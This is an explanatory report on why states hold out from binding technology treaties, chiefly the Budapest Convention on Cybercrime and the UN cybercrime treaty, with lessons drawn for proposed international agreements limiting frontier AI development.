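# Why states decline to join binding technology treaties, and what that predicts for AI agreements

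## What it means for a state to stay out of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. Governments have written treaties to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, protect the ozone layer, and help police pursue computer crime across borders. The best-known case of states staying out of a treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. India, Russia and China have not joined it, and Brazil joined after first refusing.

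These absences have drawn fresh interest because of proposals for a frontier AI agreement. This would be a binding treaty that limits, or sets safety conditions on, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a version in which states would accept a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Drafts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) add an international authority that would monitor large training runs.

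A state that could join a treaty and has not is a holdout, whether it refuses outright, delays, or signs and goes no further. States can hold out because no world legislature can impose a treaty on an unwilling government. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in May 1969 and which took effect in January 1980, sets out the rules on consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. Once a state has consented and the treaty is in force, the state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind outside states if it becomes customary law, the unwritten law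 that grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

### From a finished text to a binding duty

Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting unless they choose a different rule, so a government may help draft a treaty and then see it adopted over its objections. Adoption does not bind any state, and the text then opens for signature. For most multilateral treaties, this is what the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) classes as simple signature: the state signals that it intends to take steps towards joining, but takes on none of the treaty's positive duties. It must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

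After signing a treaty, a state consents to be bound by it through ratification. The government deposits a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, the official keeper of its text and membership list. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties. The constitution may require a vote in parliament, but the state has not consented internationally until the government makes the deposit. The interval between signature and ratification gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, and there is usually no deadline.

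Accession has the same legal effect as ratification but requires no earlier signature. States that join a treaty late usually do so by accession, though treaties differ on when they allow it. States could accede to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change from the day after it closed for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows accession only after the treaty enters into force.

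A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, and its drafters decide what that requires. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, while the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications or accessions. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by every state on a list in its annex. Such a rule prevents a treaty from taking effect without a necessary party, meaning a state without which it cannot achieve its purpose, but it also lets any listed state block the treaty for all the others.

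A state that accepts most of a treaty can try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. The Rome Statute forbids them altogether, as do many environmental treaties. Allowing reservations can bring in states that would otherwise be unwilling or unable to take part. But other members may object to a reservation, and can declare that the treaty will not apply between them and the reserving state.

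Whether and how a state can leave a treaty depends first on the treaty's terms. If there is no exit clause, a state can leave if all the other parties consent, or on twelve months' notice if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Among 86 agreements in a dataset that Finke cites, a notice period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile, so most require longer notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires a departing state to cite extraordinary events. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, but the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate, so even whether a state is outside a treaty can be disputed.

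### Treaties and declarations

Governments also sign many texts that are not legally binding. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a short guide to human rights terms, notes that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no binding obligations. A text called a declaration can still be a treaty, however, because the Vienna Convention defines a treaty by its content, "whatever its particular designation". The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on how to distinguish binding from non-binding texts.

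*Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out the provisional view of the Commission's drafting committee that an agreement's legal status depends on whether the participants intended to be legally bound. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, although other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, a lawyer has to weigh all the elements together, case by case, and a title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the question by itself. The committee declined to treat a non-binding clause as creating a legal presumption, partly because some members feared this would let states write texts that look binding and then disown them.

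Non-binding texts can later acquire legal force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not meant to bind anyone, but its provisions have since become binding as customary law. Still, a government that signs a declaration has not consented to anything a court could hold it to, so its signature is weak evidence that it would ratify a treaty on the same subject.

### Ways of staying out

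The states that have not joined the Vienna Convention illustrate most of the ways to stay out of a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* page, the official record of who has joined, lists 118 parties. France and India appear neither as parties nor as signatories. Fifteen of the 45 signatories, including Iran, Pakistan, Kenya and the United States, have never ratified the convention.

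The United States still has not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but in practice it accepts much of what the treaty contains. It signed in April 1970, and the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) contains the letter in which President Nixon urged senators to consent to ratification. The State Department considers many of the Convention's provisions to be customary law, according to a statement in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

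Other states joined late. Nigeria and Brazil signed on the same day, but Nigeria ratified ten weeks after the text opened for signature, while Brazil took forty years. Bahrain and Iceland acceded in September 2025. A list of refusers drawn up in 2008 would have included Brazil, which ratified about a year later.

The Soviet Union acceded to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1986 and China in 1997, both with reservations to Article 66, which covers settling disputes through the International Court of Justice, arbitration or conciliation. Cuba entered a similar reservation because it would not accept a procedure that lets one side take a dispute to judges without the other side's consent. These states are parties to the treaty, but they have stayed out of the part that would let somebody else decide whether they had broken some of its rules. Denmark, Finland and Iceland responded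 that they would not consider themselves bound by the substantive rules linked to the excluded procedures in their relations with any state making such a reservation. The treaty's obligations can therefore differ from one pair of members to another.

A government may also support a rival treaty on the same subject. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if one state has joined both treaties and another has joined only one, the treaty they share governs between them. Two states that have each joined a different one have no treaty in common. A state that backs a rival treaty is usually willing to be bound on the subject but objects to the particular terms or to the forum that produced them. Withdrawal is different because the state once accepted the terms, so the question is what changed.

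These categories differ in law, and they also include governments that never refused a treaty but did not get round to joining. The UN Secretary-General's Millennium Report attributed the absence of many countries to a lack of expertise and resources, especially where a treaty requires new national laws. When the Secretary-General invited leaders to sign and ratify treaties at the Millennium Summit in September 2000, 84 countries took 274 treaty actions in connection with the event. It seems likelier that a fair number of these governments had no strong objection and needed an occasion to act than that so many changed their minds about so many treaties at once.

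Domestic procedure accounts for other delays. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) studied a large number of investment treaties between pairs of states and found that greater legal hurdles at home slow ratification. By contrast, Uppsala University (2026) attributes China's delays less to legislative gridlock than to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. A state's failure to ratify can therefore reflect either a stalled domestic process or a deliberate choice. Other states stay out because they are not allowed to join. When Bulgaria and Mongolia joined the Vienna Convention, they complained that its membership rules excluded certain states.

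### What different kinds of evidence can show

Governments often explain publicly why they refuse to join a treaty. Their explanations show which objections they were willing to defend in front of others, but don't prove that those objections decided the matter. A state that does not want foreign police reading data on its territory may find it more comfortable to complain that it had no part in drafting the treaty, since that complaint is easy to make and sounds like a demand for fairness.

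If drafters remove the obstacle a state cited for staying out, the stated reason was probably sincere if the state then joins, and probably not if it raises a new objection. This inference is never certain, because governments change, trade partners apply pressure and the technology advances, often all in the same few years. Comparing treaties can also show that a stated reason is incomplete. A state that rejects one treaty in the name of sovereignty but accepts intrusive inspections under another must have had some further reason for the rejection. But treaties differ in many ways at once, and it takes judgment to say which difference mattered.

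The comparison is also biased toward memorable cases. Scholars study conspicuous refusals but not the hundreds of routine ratifications, so a reader of case histories will think refusal is more common, and more principled, than it is. Reputations form in the same way. Latin American states have long been known for signing treaties and then failing to ratify them. Schulz and Levick tested this in *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation* with survival analysis, which estimates how long an event takes to happen and can include cases where it has not happened yet. They found no difference in ratification between Latin America and North America or Europe.

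Statistical studies of ratification correct for selective memory and can reveal patterns that no single case would. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, found that states are slower to join disarmament treaties that impose a high degree of obligation. However, averages give Iceland the same weight as China, which matters much more for a treaty that depends on a few necessary parties than for one that works better with each new member. Ratification dates also don't show states' motives.

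In a formal model, a theorist assumes what each state gains and loses by joining a treaty, then works out which agreements would hold. The theorist can show that a state with those interests would do better outside the treaty, so its objection is more than rhetoric. The model cannot show that real governments have those interests, and its result may depend on a number nobody has measured, such as how much a country would lose by slowing its AI industry.

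Governments' conduct towards AI agreements is the most direct evidence, because it concerns the right subject and, in large part, the right states, but it is also the most recent. Much of it consists of signatures. According to Uppsala University, signing is public and easy, and often aimed at an international audience, while ratification is slower and harder because interest groups at home have to accept the agreement as legitimate. It adds that the same gap between signing and ratification is now opening in AI.

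## The reasons governments gave for refusing the Budapest Convention

Officials from India, Russia and Brazil have publicly explained why their governments stayed out of the Budapest Convention, and China has argued for handling cybercrime in a different forum. Most of the specific complaints are about a few of the convention's articles, and the most disputed one is easy to misdescribe.

### What the Convention requires

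The Budapest Convention, formally the Convention on Cybercrime, is a criminal justice treaty. Each party must criminalize certain acts under its own law. *India and the Budapest Convention* (Seger, 2016) lists offences ranging from illegal access to a computer system to computer-related fraud and child pornography. Article 10 of the treaty adds copyright infringement. Alexander Seger was Executive Secretary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties meet, so he knew the treaty well and also wanted India to join it.

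Each party must also give its police the power to order the quick preservation of data, search computers and seize what they find, and obtain traffic data, the records of who communicated with whom and when. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including a murder where that evidence is a phone's location history. Kovacs, in *India and the Budapest Convention*, a 2016 study of whether India should sign, notes that Article 15 requires safeguards such as independent supervision but leaves nearly all the detail to domestic law.

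The remaining duties concern cooperation. Police normally have no authority abroad, so they get foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to gather it. Each party must name an authority to send and answer these requests. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *International Cooperation in Cybercrime*, the Convention's own procedure matters most between states that have no assistance treaty with each other. Parties also run contact points that foreign police can reach at any hour.

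### Who wrote it and how others join

The Council of Europe is a human rights and rule-of-law organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Convention with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the text on 8 November 2001. The Convention opened for signature in Budapest two weeks later and entered into force in July 2004. Seger thinks the timing helped, because by 2001 computer crime was serious enough to justify a treaty but did not yet touch national security closely enough to prevent agreement.

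Council of Europe members and the four other negotiating states could sign and ratify. Any other state has to accede under Article 37, which requires an invitation approved unanimously by the existing parties. The invitations that Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia received in September 2025 expire after five years, according to the Council of Europe's *Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia have been invited to accede* (2025). Kazakhstan received its invitation in April 2023, and its parliament approved accession in September 2026 (Тастанова, *По цифровому следу*, 2026).

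The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, two states that had signed without ratifying, and 13 that had been invited to join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* records accessions by Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October, which bring the total to 84, up from 49 in August 2016. Many of the newer members are outside Europe, including Cameroon, Tunisia, Fiji, Ecuador, Rwanda and Papua New Guinea, which all joined between December 2023 and May 2026.

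### Absence from the drafting table

India's most familiar complaint is that it had no part in drafting the treaty, and some other governments in the Global South share it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) quotes a description of the treaty as "in name and spirit a European convention", which some of these governments dismissed as unrepresentative.

India's Ministry of External Affairs gave its reasons in a written reply to a parliamentary inquiry, printed in the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs' *India and International Law Including Extradition Treaties with Foreign Countries* (2021). The ministry supported the Convention's objectives in principle, but it considered the treaty a "regional initiative", wanted it to be more broad-based, and had "reservations about some of the provisions", which it did not name. It also thought that so much of the world had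 not accepted the treaty because it originated outside the United Nations.

India had no part in negotiating the Budapest Convention, as the complaint says, but this is a weak explanation for its refusal because India has joined other treaties that it did not help to write. In 2012 it became a party to a convention on mutual assistance in tax matters that the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had drawn up without it. Seger adds that in 2016 India requested and received an invitation to join a Council of Europe treaty on the transfer of sentenced prisoners. Helping to draft a treaty also does not guarantee that a country will commit to it quickly. South Africa negotiated and signed the Budapest Convention but had not ratified it fifteen years later. India spent five years negotiating the rival UN Convention against Cybercrime. It was not among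 the 82 signatories in mid-September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026), but its foreign minister signed later that month.

Kovacs concludes that governments that object to being excluded from the drafting are really objecting to the treaty's content. The negotiators put in what mattered to them, and India's priorities got little space. Her main example is terrorism, which the Convention's list of crimes does not mention, although the Indian government tends to discuss cybersecurity as a question of terrorism. The Convention's police powers cover evidence of any crime, so the omission matters less than it first appears to. India also wanted rules for attacks that governments carry out or sponsor, and a criminal justice treaty cannot supply those.

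Brazil's objection fits Kovacs's reading. Before it joined, Brazil reportedly objected that the intellectual property provisions did not suit a developing, emerging market. Article 10 refers to several copyright treaties, including two sponsored by the World Intellectual Property Organization that about half the world's states had not signed when Kovacs wrote. The article is milder than the complaint suggests, because a party does not have to apply any listed treaty it has not joined, though it must still treat infringement as a crime. Kovacs adds that citing these treaties in a widely adopted convention may gradually help make them the expected standard, even for states that rejected them.

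Another complaint about exclusion concerned future changes to the convention. The Weekend Leader's *India can't be guest member of EU Budapest Convention* (2018) reports a speech in which Gulshan Rai, then India's National Cyber Security Coordinator, complained that India could become a member, "but we cannot participate in making or changing the law". He was only partly right, because any party may propose an amendment, and the parties consult regularly and can negotiate additional protocols. But under Article 44 the Committee of Ministers, on which India would not have a seat, decides whether to adopt an amendment, after consulting the parties that are not Council members. Samuel (2019), in *Despite having brought its legal framework largely in consonance*, a reply to a reader's question at an Indian defence think tank, calls this a "convoluted two-tier system of membership".

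Rai's version is harder to dismiss than the complaint about 2001, because joining would not solve the problem. The United States, Japan and Canada accept the same second-tier position, but they helped to write the original text. Australia, Israel, Panama, Sri Lanka and others accepted it without having done so. They presumably thought the practical help was worth having, or that they would have had little influence over the text anyway. A state that expects to be one of the world's largest digital economies may reasonably mind a second-tier position more.

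### What Article 32(b) permits

The most disputed provision, Article 32, deals with cross-border data access, which means police in one state obtaining computer data stored in another. It allows a party to do this without asking the other party in two situations. Paragraph (a) covers data that is open to the public, such as an ordinary web page, and has caused little controversy. Paragraph (b) covers data that is not public.

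Paragraph (b) applies only to data in the territory of another party, so it gives no authority over data in India or any other non-member. The police must use a computer system in their own territory, so the clause does not let them send officers abroad. They must also have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with the lawful authority to disclose the data to them. If they have that consent, they do not have to notify the other state or ask its permission.

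Suppose police in Japan are investigating an extortion case and want messages from an email account that a Canadian company runs on servers in Canada. Both countries are parties to the convention. If the account holder agrees to open the mailbox at a Tokyo police station and show officers the messages, Article 32(b) allows the officers to read and copy them without telling anyone in Canada, because the account holder has authority over the messages and has agreed freely.

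If the account holder refuses, the police might write to the company instead. Critics usually have this case in mind, and they overestimate what Article 32 lets the police do in it. In a December 2014 guidance note quoted by Kovacs, the Cybercrime Convention Committee said that service providers are "unlikely to be able to consent validly and voluntarily" to disclosing their users' data, because they normally hold the data without owning or controlling it. The Japanese police would therefore have to make a mutual legal assistance request. The Canadian authorities would check the request against Canadian law and the grounds for refusal, and if it passed, they would use their own powers to obtain the messages. A company could still consent to disclosing its own data. For example, if criminals hacked a Japanese retailer that kept its security logs on a rented server in Canada, the retailer could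 let the police read those logs.

Article 32(b) also does not allow the police to guess the suspect's password or exploit a security flaw, since neither involves consent. The claim that it lets foreign police search servers at will is therefore wrong. Samuel correctly writes that the Convention provides for cross-border investigations without the permission of the country where the data is, but does not mention that someone else with authority over the data has to agree, which makes the clause narrow.

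There is still a problem when the police have consent. Kovacs describes a government hostile to India that claims somebody used a computer in India to commit a crime, and says the computer's owner has agreed to let its police look inside. If both states were parties, that government would not have to tell India about the search, so Indian officials could not check whether the owner had agreed, or had agreed freely. The guidance note presumes that the parties form a "community of trust". That fairly described the states that wrote the treaty, but it becomes less convincing as membership grows.

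India would have some protection as a member, since Article 37 lets any party block an invitation to a newcomer. But India could not use that veto to remove a state that had already joined, and relations between members can deteriorate. Staying out gives India the protection it wants on this narrow point, because Article 32(b) then does not apply to data in India at all.

Domestic production orders threaten India's control over data more than Article 32(b) does. If the Canadian company in the example had an office in Tokyo, the Japanese police could serve a production order there under Japanese law, requiring it to hand over the messages wherever it kept them. The order would not depend on the company's consent, and the guidance note puts domestic orders outside Article 32. The committee found in 2014 that many parties used production orders this way to reach data abroad. Whether a state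 may do so is contested, but India's absence from the Convention does not stop another government from trying.

Members have also wanted to go further than the 2001 text. Around 2013 the committee considered five proposals to relax the limits on cross-border access through an additional protocol. Privacy groups and companies objected almost unanimously, the parties could not agree among themselves, and the proposals stalled. The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, instead lets police ask a service provider in another member state directly for subscriber information, meaning the details that identify an account holder. If Japan and Canada were both parties to it, the Japanese police could ask the Canadian company to identify who registered the mailbox, but they would still need another way to get the messages. Members have been slow to ratify the protocol, with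 the third ratification coming nearly four years after it opened (Council of Europe, *Hungary became the third state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*, 2026).

Governments that objected in the 2010s could not have been objecting to the protocol, but they could see that some members wanted wider access. A member could have stayed out of any protocol and kept to the original terms, but it would still have belonged to an organisation in which others were pressing for that change.

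### Sovereignty and the choice of forum

Russia's case against the convention centred on Article 32(b), which Kovacs calls the main reason for its refusal. Russia could not object that it had been excluded from the drafting, because it was a member of the Council of Europe when the Council's members negotiated the treaty. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2013, Boris Vasiliev of the Russian foreign ministry argued that the clause let foreign authorities reach the data of other countries' citizens with only the permission of a service provider or another company that processed the data. He linked this to mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed a few months earlier.

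The committee's guidance note contradicts this reading, but it appeared fourteen months after Vasiliev spoke. In 2013 one could argue that a company holding the data had "lawful authority" to disclose it, particularly if its terms of service said so. The link to the National Security Agency was always weak, because Article 32(b) covers evidence for criminal investigations and requires voluntary consent, and secret collection by an intelligence agency involves neither.

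Russia still did not sign after the guidance note partly addressed its objection to the company-consent reading, which suggests that it had other objections. This is weak evidence, since the note left the treaty's text unchanged, and Russia had annexed Crimea earlier that year and wrecked its relations with most of the Council's other members. Russia's later diplomacy is better evidence of its aims. In 2017 its diplomats circulated a complete draft of a UN cybercrime convention. Just Security describes the motive as replacing the Budapest Convention as the main international standard with a treaty closer to the idea of a state-controlled internet. A government with that aim would have had reason to stay out of the Budapest Convention even without Article 32(b).

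China's objection is easier to infer than to quote. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project on cyber diplomacy, notes that China is neither a party to the Convention nor an observer, and that it has consistently backed Russia's proposals for a UN treaty. The passages it cites from China's *Strategy on Cyberspace Cooperation* support UN work against cybercrime and cyberterrorism and contain no objection to particular articles of the Convention. China has signed the UN convention on transnational organised crime and belongs to Interpol, so it does not reject international police cooperation as such. It seems to prefer a forum where it has a full say from the start and Western governments cannot settle the text among themselves.

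India shared that preference. In July 2015 it joined Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa in the Ufa Declaration, which called for a binding UN instrument on the criminal use of information technology. Joining the Budapest Convention would have worked against that goal, because Western governments were encouraging accessions while resisting a universal treaty, and each accession made their position easier to defend. Kovacs asks whether India, by signing, would inadvertently have helped to stall the UN effort. Seger replied in 2016 that a binding UN treaty was unlikely in the coming years, given how little the UN had achieved on the subject since 1990. If so, India was giving up real cooperation for a treaty that might never exist. The UN did later produce one, so holding out for it was more realistic than Seger thought at the time.

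### Weak mutual legal assistance

India's other main complaint is that the Convention's mutual legal assistance is slow and too easy to refuse. Most of the evidence comes from the Convention's own institutions. The committee's 2014 assessment found the process so complex, lengthy and costly that investigators often avoided it, and sometimes abandoned the investigation. Replies normally took between six and 24 months. That gives a suspect plenty of time to delete the evidence, unless the police have first used the Convention's procedure for preserving it.

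Parties can also refuse each other's requests for help on broad grounds. Kovacs considers what would happen if India asked another party for help under section 66F of its Information Technology Act, which makes cyberterrorism a specific offence. If the two states had their own assistance treaty, its conditions would apply in most cases, and many such treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries. If they had no treaty, the other state could refuse under Article 27 if it considered the offence political or found that helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. In their explanatory report, the drafters urge states to use these grounds narrowly. But when critics in the United States worried about having to assist foreign prosecutions, the Justice Department replied that "essential interests" would let it refuse any request that violated the Constitution.

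The complaint is accurate, but a weak benefit is only a reason to be indifferent to a treaty. To refuse one, a government would also need to see some drawback in joining. Samuel thought in 2019 that India's bilateral assistance treaties seemed adequate, but Kovacs cites a report that replies under that system took three years and four months on average. That figure may not measure the same thing as the Convention's figures, but at face value the Convention's procedure was slow and India's alternative was slower. Samuel's more careful point is that nobody had shown that joining speeds up criminal cases, and the available evidence does little to settle the matter. Seger reports that in 2015 the parties other than the United States sent about 140,000 requests directly to six large American providers and received data in 60 per cent of cases on average. India sent about 20,000 to the same companies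 and received data in 48 per cent. Membership might explain part of the gap, but so might the quality of the requests or the mix of companies, since more than half of India's went to Facebook.

In those 20,000 requests, Indian authorities asked American companies to disclose data voluntarily, without going through the American government. Critics worried about India's sovereignty feared that foreign police would do much the same in India. India was not alone in holding both positions. A working group of the Convention's committee observed that ministries may oppose foreign access to data on their territory while tolerating their own authorities' access to data elsewhere.

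India's objections to Article 32(b) and to mutual legal assistance are also in tension. India objects that Article 32(b) lets other states obtain data without India's approval, and that the mutual legal assistance provisions let other states refuse India's requests. A government can coherently want firm duties for others and full discretion for itself, but no treaty that gives all its members the same duties can provide both.

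### The cost of changing the law, and disputes inside governments

The need for new national laws can delay a state's accession, but it explains little about India's case, because India had already made most of the changes. Indian and Council of Europe officials worked together on the reform of the Information Technology Act in 2007 and 2008, and Seger and Kovacs agree that the reform brought Indian law broadly into line with the Convention. A Council of Europe table compares Indian provisions with the Convention's articles. The Council asked India to join in 2009, but India has not joined.

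The Convention requires police who collect traffic data in real time to tie the collection to specified communications, which rules out gathering it indiscriminately. Kovacs notes that Indian law lacks this protection. Section 69B of the Indian act lets the government authorise the collection of traffic data from any computer resource for cybersecurity. Joining might therefore have obliged India to narrow a surveillance power, which would have given agencies that use it a reason to prefer the status quo. No Indian official appears to have given this reason, and officials would be unlikely to volunteer it.

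The evidence that Indian officials disagreed among themselves is indirect. Seger reports that after the 2014 guidance note confirmed that Article 32(b) was narrow, some of his counterparts in the Indian government complained that it was too limited and that police needed further options. The earlier sovereignty objection may have been a pretext, replaced once somebody had answered it. It is at least as likely that different officials sincerely held the two objections, since investigators who need evidence from American servers have reason to want wide cross-border access, and officials who guard against foreign intrusion have reason to fear it.

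Rai's 2018 speech shows a milder form of the same difficulty. According to the Indian news report, he complained about the amendment rules. The Council of Europe's *11th India Cyber Security Summit* (2018), a note on the same event, instead mentions his concern about states that claim jurisdiction over data beyond their borders. He may well have raised both, but a historian with only one account would attribute India's refusal to a different cause depending on which account it was.

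Parliament and the foreign ministry also approached the question differently. The ministry told the Lok Sabha committee in writing that it might examine the Convention more closely after deliberations on India's data protection bill, and pointed to the UN process in the meantime. The committee praised that process but recommended that India also use its strength in information technology to gain entry to regional cybersecurity arrangements. Five years earlier, Seger had concluded that the obstacle was mainly diplomacy and foreign policy, and to a lesser extent criminal justice. He had an interest in thinking so, because it implied that nothing was wrong with the treaty. Still, India had adopted much of the Convention's content but kept refusing to join, which fits his conclusion.

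In Pakistan, by contrast, the internal dispute reached a courtroom. During a case about hate material on social media, a ministry told the court that officials had met to consider signing the Convention and that the agencies had not supported the proposal. Dawn's *Why Pakistan is not joining global forum on cybercrime* reports that the agencies objected because Israel, which Pakistan did not recognise as a state, had signed, and that they thought Pakistan had to be careful because India was seriously considering signing. According to Business Recorder, the foreign ministry filed a separate reply that called the Convention "highly intrusive" and said that China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore regarded it as a regional initiative. Malaysia has since been invited to accede. Drafters could in principle have changed the text to meet the foreign ministry's complaint, but no change to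 the text would have met the agencies' objections to other countries' membership.

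## What the holdouts did later

Governments' later actions help in judging the reasons they gave for refusing the Budapest Convention. Brazil acceded although the text had not changed. The United Nations then produced a cybercrime treaty that every state could help write, which removed India's best-known objection, but India still took eleven months to sign it.

### Brazil accepts the text it had refused

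Brazilian officials had called the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime biased towards the West, and Brazil had backed the 2015 Ufa Declaration, in which the BRICS states called for a UN treaty. In 2019 the government began the accession process, and the Council of Europe invited Brazil to join that December. Congress approved the treaty in December 2021, after a year of attacks on government systems, one of which had taken the health ministry's vaccination records offline days earlier. Brazil acceded on 30 November 2022, and the Convention took effect there on 1 March 2023.

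All of the old objections still had a basis. The Convention still required parties to treat copyright infringement as a crime, Article 32(b) still allowed cross-border data access with a user's consent, and Brazil still had no seat on the committee that decides on amendments. The 2014 guidance note had narrowed the interpretation of Article 32(b), but Brazil waited another five years before applying to join.

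The government had started the process two years before the attacks of 2021, so the attacks cannot have caused it, though they may well have hurried Congress along. Two years between invitation and approval was a short time compared with the forty Brazil took to ratify the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

A change of government fits the dates better. Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and moved Brazil's foreign policy closer to the United States, and the application followed within the year. If this is right, the complaint about Western bias was a sincere expression of Brazil's earlier foreign policy, and Brazil dropped it when that policy changed. Amending the treaty could not have resolved a complaint about who wrote it, but a new president could drop the complaint in a few months.

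Brazilian law had also moved closer to the Convention. By 2014 Congress had made it a crime to break into a computer and had set rules for police access to internet records, which made accession easier. But Brazil had these laws for years before it joined, so they do not explain its decision.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whose earlier governments had stayed out of the Convention, returned to the presidency in January 2023, two months before it took effect for Brazil. His government let it take effect and published the decree that gave it force in Brazilian law. Either his government no longer thought the Convention's terms harmful, or it thought them less harmful than the embarrassment of leaving a treaty that Brazil had just joined. Because of the second possibility, letting the Convention take effect is weaker evidence of a change of view than a fresh decision to join would have been.

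Brazil acceded to the Budapest Convention in the middle of the UN's negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. Those negotiations still produced the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Brazil signed it on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

### The UN treaty and its terms

The UN treaty grew out of the draft that Russia circulated in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations, though only a minority of the UN's members supported the resolution, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. The United States firmly opposed it, and EU Cyber Direct notes that much of American cyber diplomacy had gone into promoting the Budapest Convention as the global model.

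After losing the vote, the opponents took part in the negotiations. Up to 155 countries joined the three years of talks, according to *CoE at the Signing Ceremony of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), a note by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which acts as the treaty's secretariat. The negotiating committee approved a draft in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 24 December.

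Russia had started the process but did not get the treaty it wanted. With China, Iran and India, it pushed to add many offences, including speech that officials judged to promote terrorism or extremism or to threaten national security. Just Security credits a coalition of democracies with keeping these out. On the last day of the talks, Iran tried and failed to remove the remaining human rights safeguards. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, published in August 2026, reports that Russia disagrees with some of the treaty's provisions. The Russian government planned to send the treaty to parliament by the end of the year and ratify it with reservations, but had not made their scope public.

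The finished text draws heavily on the Budapest Convention, and states can join both. The two treaties differ on several points that had kept governments out of the Budapest Convention.

| Point in dispute | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who could negotiate | Council of Europe members and four other states | Every UN member |
| How an outsider joins | By unanimous invitation of the parties | By its own decision |
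| Who adopts amendments | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers | The parties |
| Police access to data abroad with a user's consent | Article 32(b) allows it | No such clause |
| Copyright infringement | A required offence | Not an offence under the treaty |
| Refusing assistance on grounds of sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sharing evidence of crimes outside the treaty's own list | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum penalty of at least four years |

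The top five rows favour the critics, but the sixth does not. India had complained that other states could refuse its requests too easily, and the UN treaty lets them refuse on the same broad grounds. A party may also refuse a request that discriminates on grounds such as religion, nationality or political opinion. Extradition requires that the act be a crime in both countries, as Sharma (2025) explains in a brief for an Indian defence institute. A government had little more reason to join the new treaty than the old one if it mainly wanted faster and firmer assistance, but a good deal more if it cared most about the forum or Article 32(b).

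China had objected more to the forum that produced the Budapest Convention than to particular articles, and it signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi on the first day. Ukraine, a party to the Budapest Convention, stayed away from the UN negotiations for political reasons, since many observers saw the new treaty as a Russian Trojan horse. Ukraine objected to Russia's sponsorship, much as Pakistani agencies had objected to Israel's membership of the Budapest Convention.

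### India signs eleven months late

Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. There, 71 states and the European Union signed, although observers had expected only about 30 countries to do so. The United Nations called the ceremony one of the largest openings for a multilateral treaty in a decade. India did not sign, although it had negotiated from the start.

India did not sign the UN cybercrime treaty in Hanoi, even though it had a seat throughout the negotiations, the UN was the forum it had asked for, and the text passed without a vote against it. Its exclusion from drafting the Budapest Convention was therefore not its whole objection to that treaty, and some other concern kept it from signing the UN one, at least for a time.

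India did not sign the UN cybercrime treaty. Rao (2026), in *BRICS 2026 Supported The UN Cybercrime Treaty, Why Didn't India Sign It?*, observes that the government never announced a single reason and that it would be wrong to call its absence a rejection. Just Security says only that the participants who did not sign had internal reasons, ranging from domestic reviews to national security. Vision IAS's *Cybercrime and the crisis of global governance* (2026), a summary of an opinion piece in The Hindu, is more definite. It says that India wanted more control over its citizens' data and that the negotiators did not accommodate this. The Mainstream's *Global cybercrime treaty exposes cracks in digital governance* (2026) gives the same explanation, but it also gives the same count of sessions and consultations as the Vision IAS summary, so it may not be an independent source.

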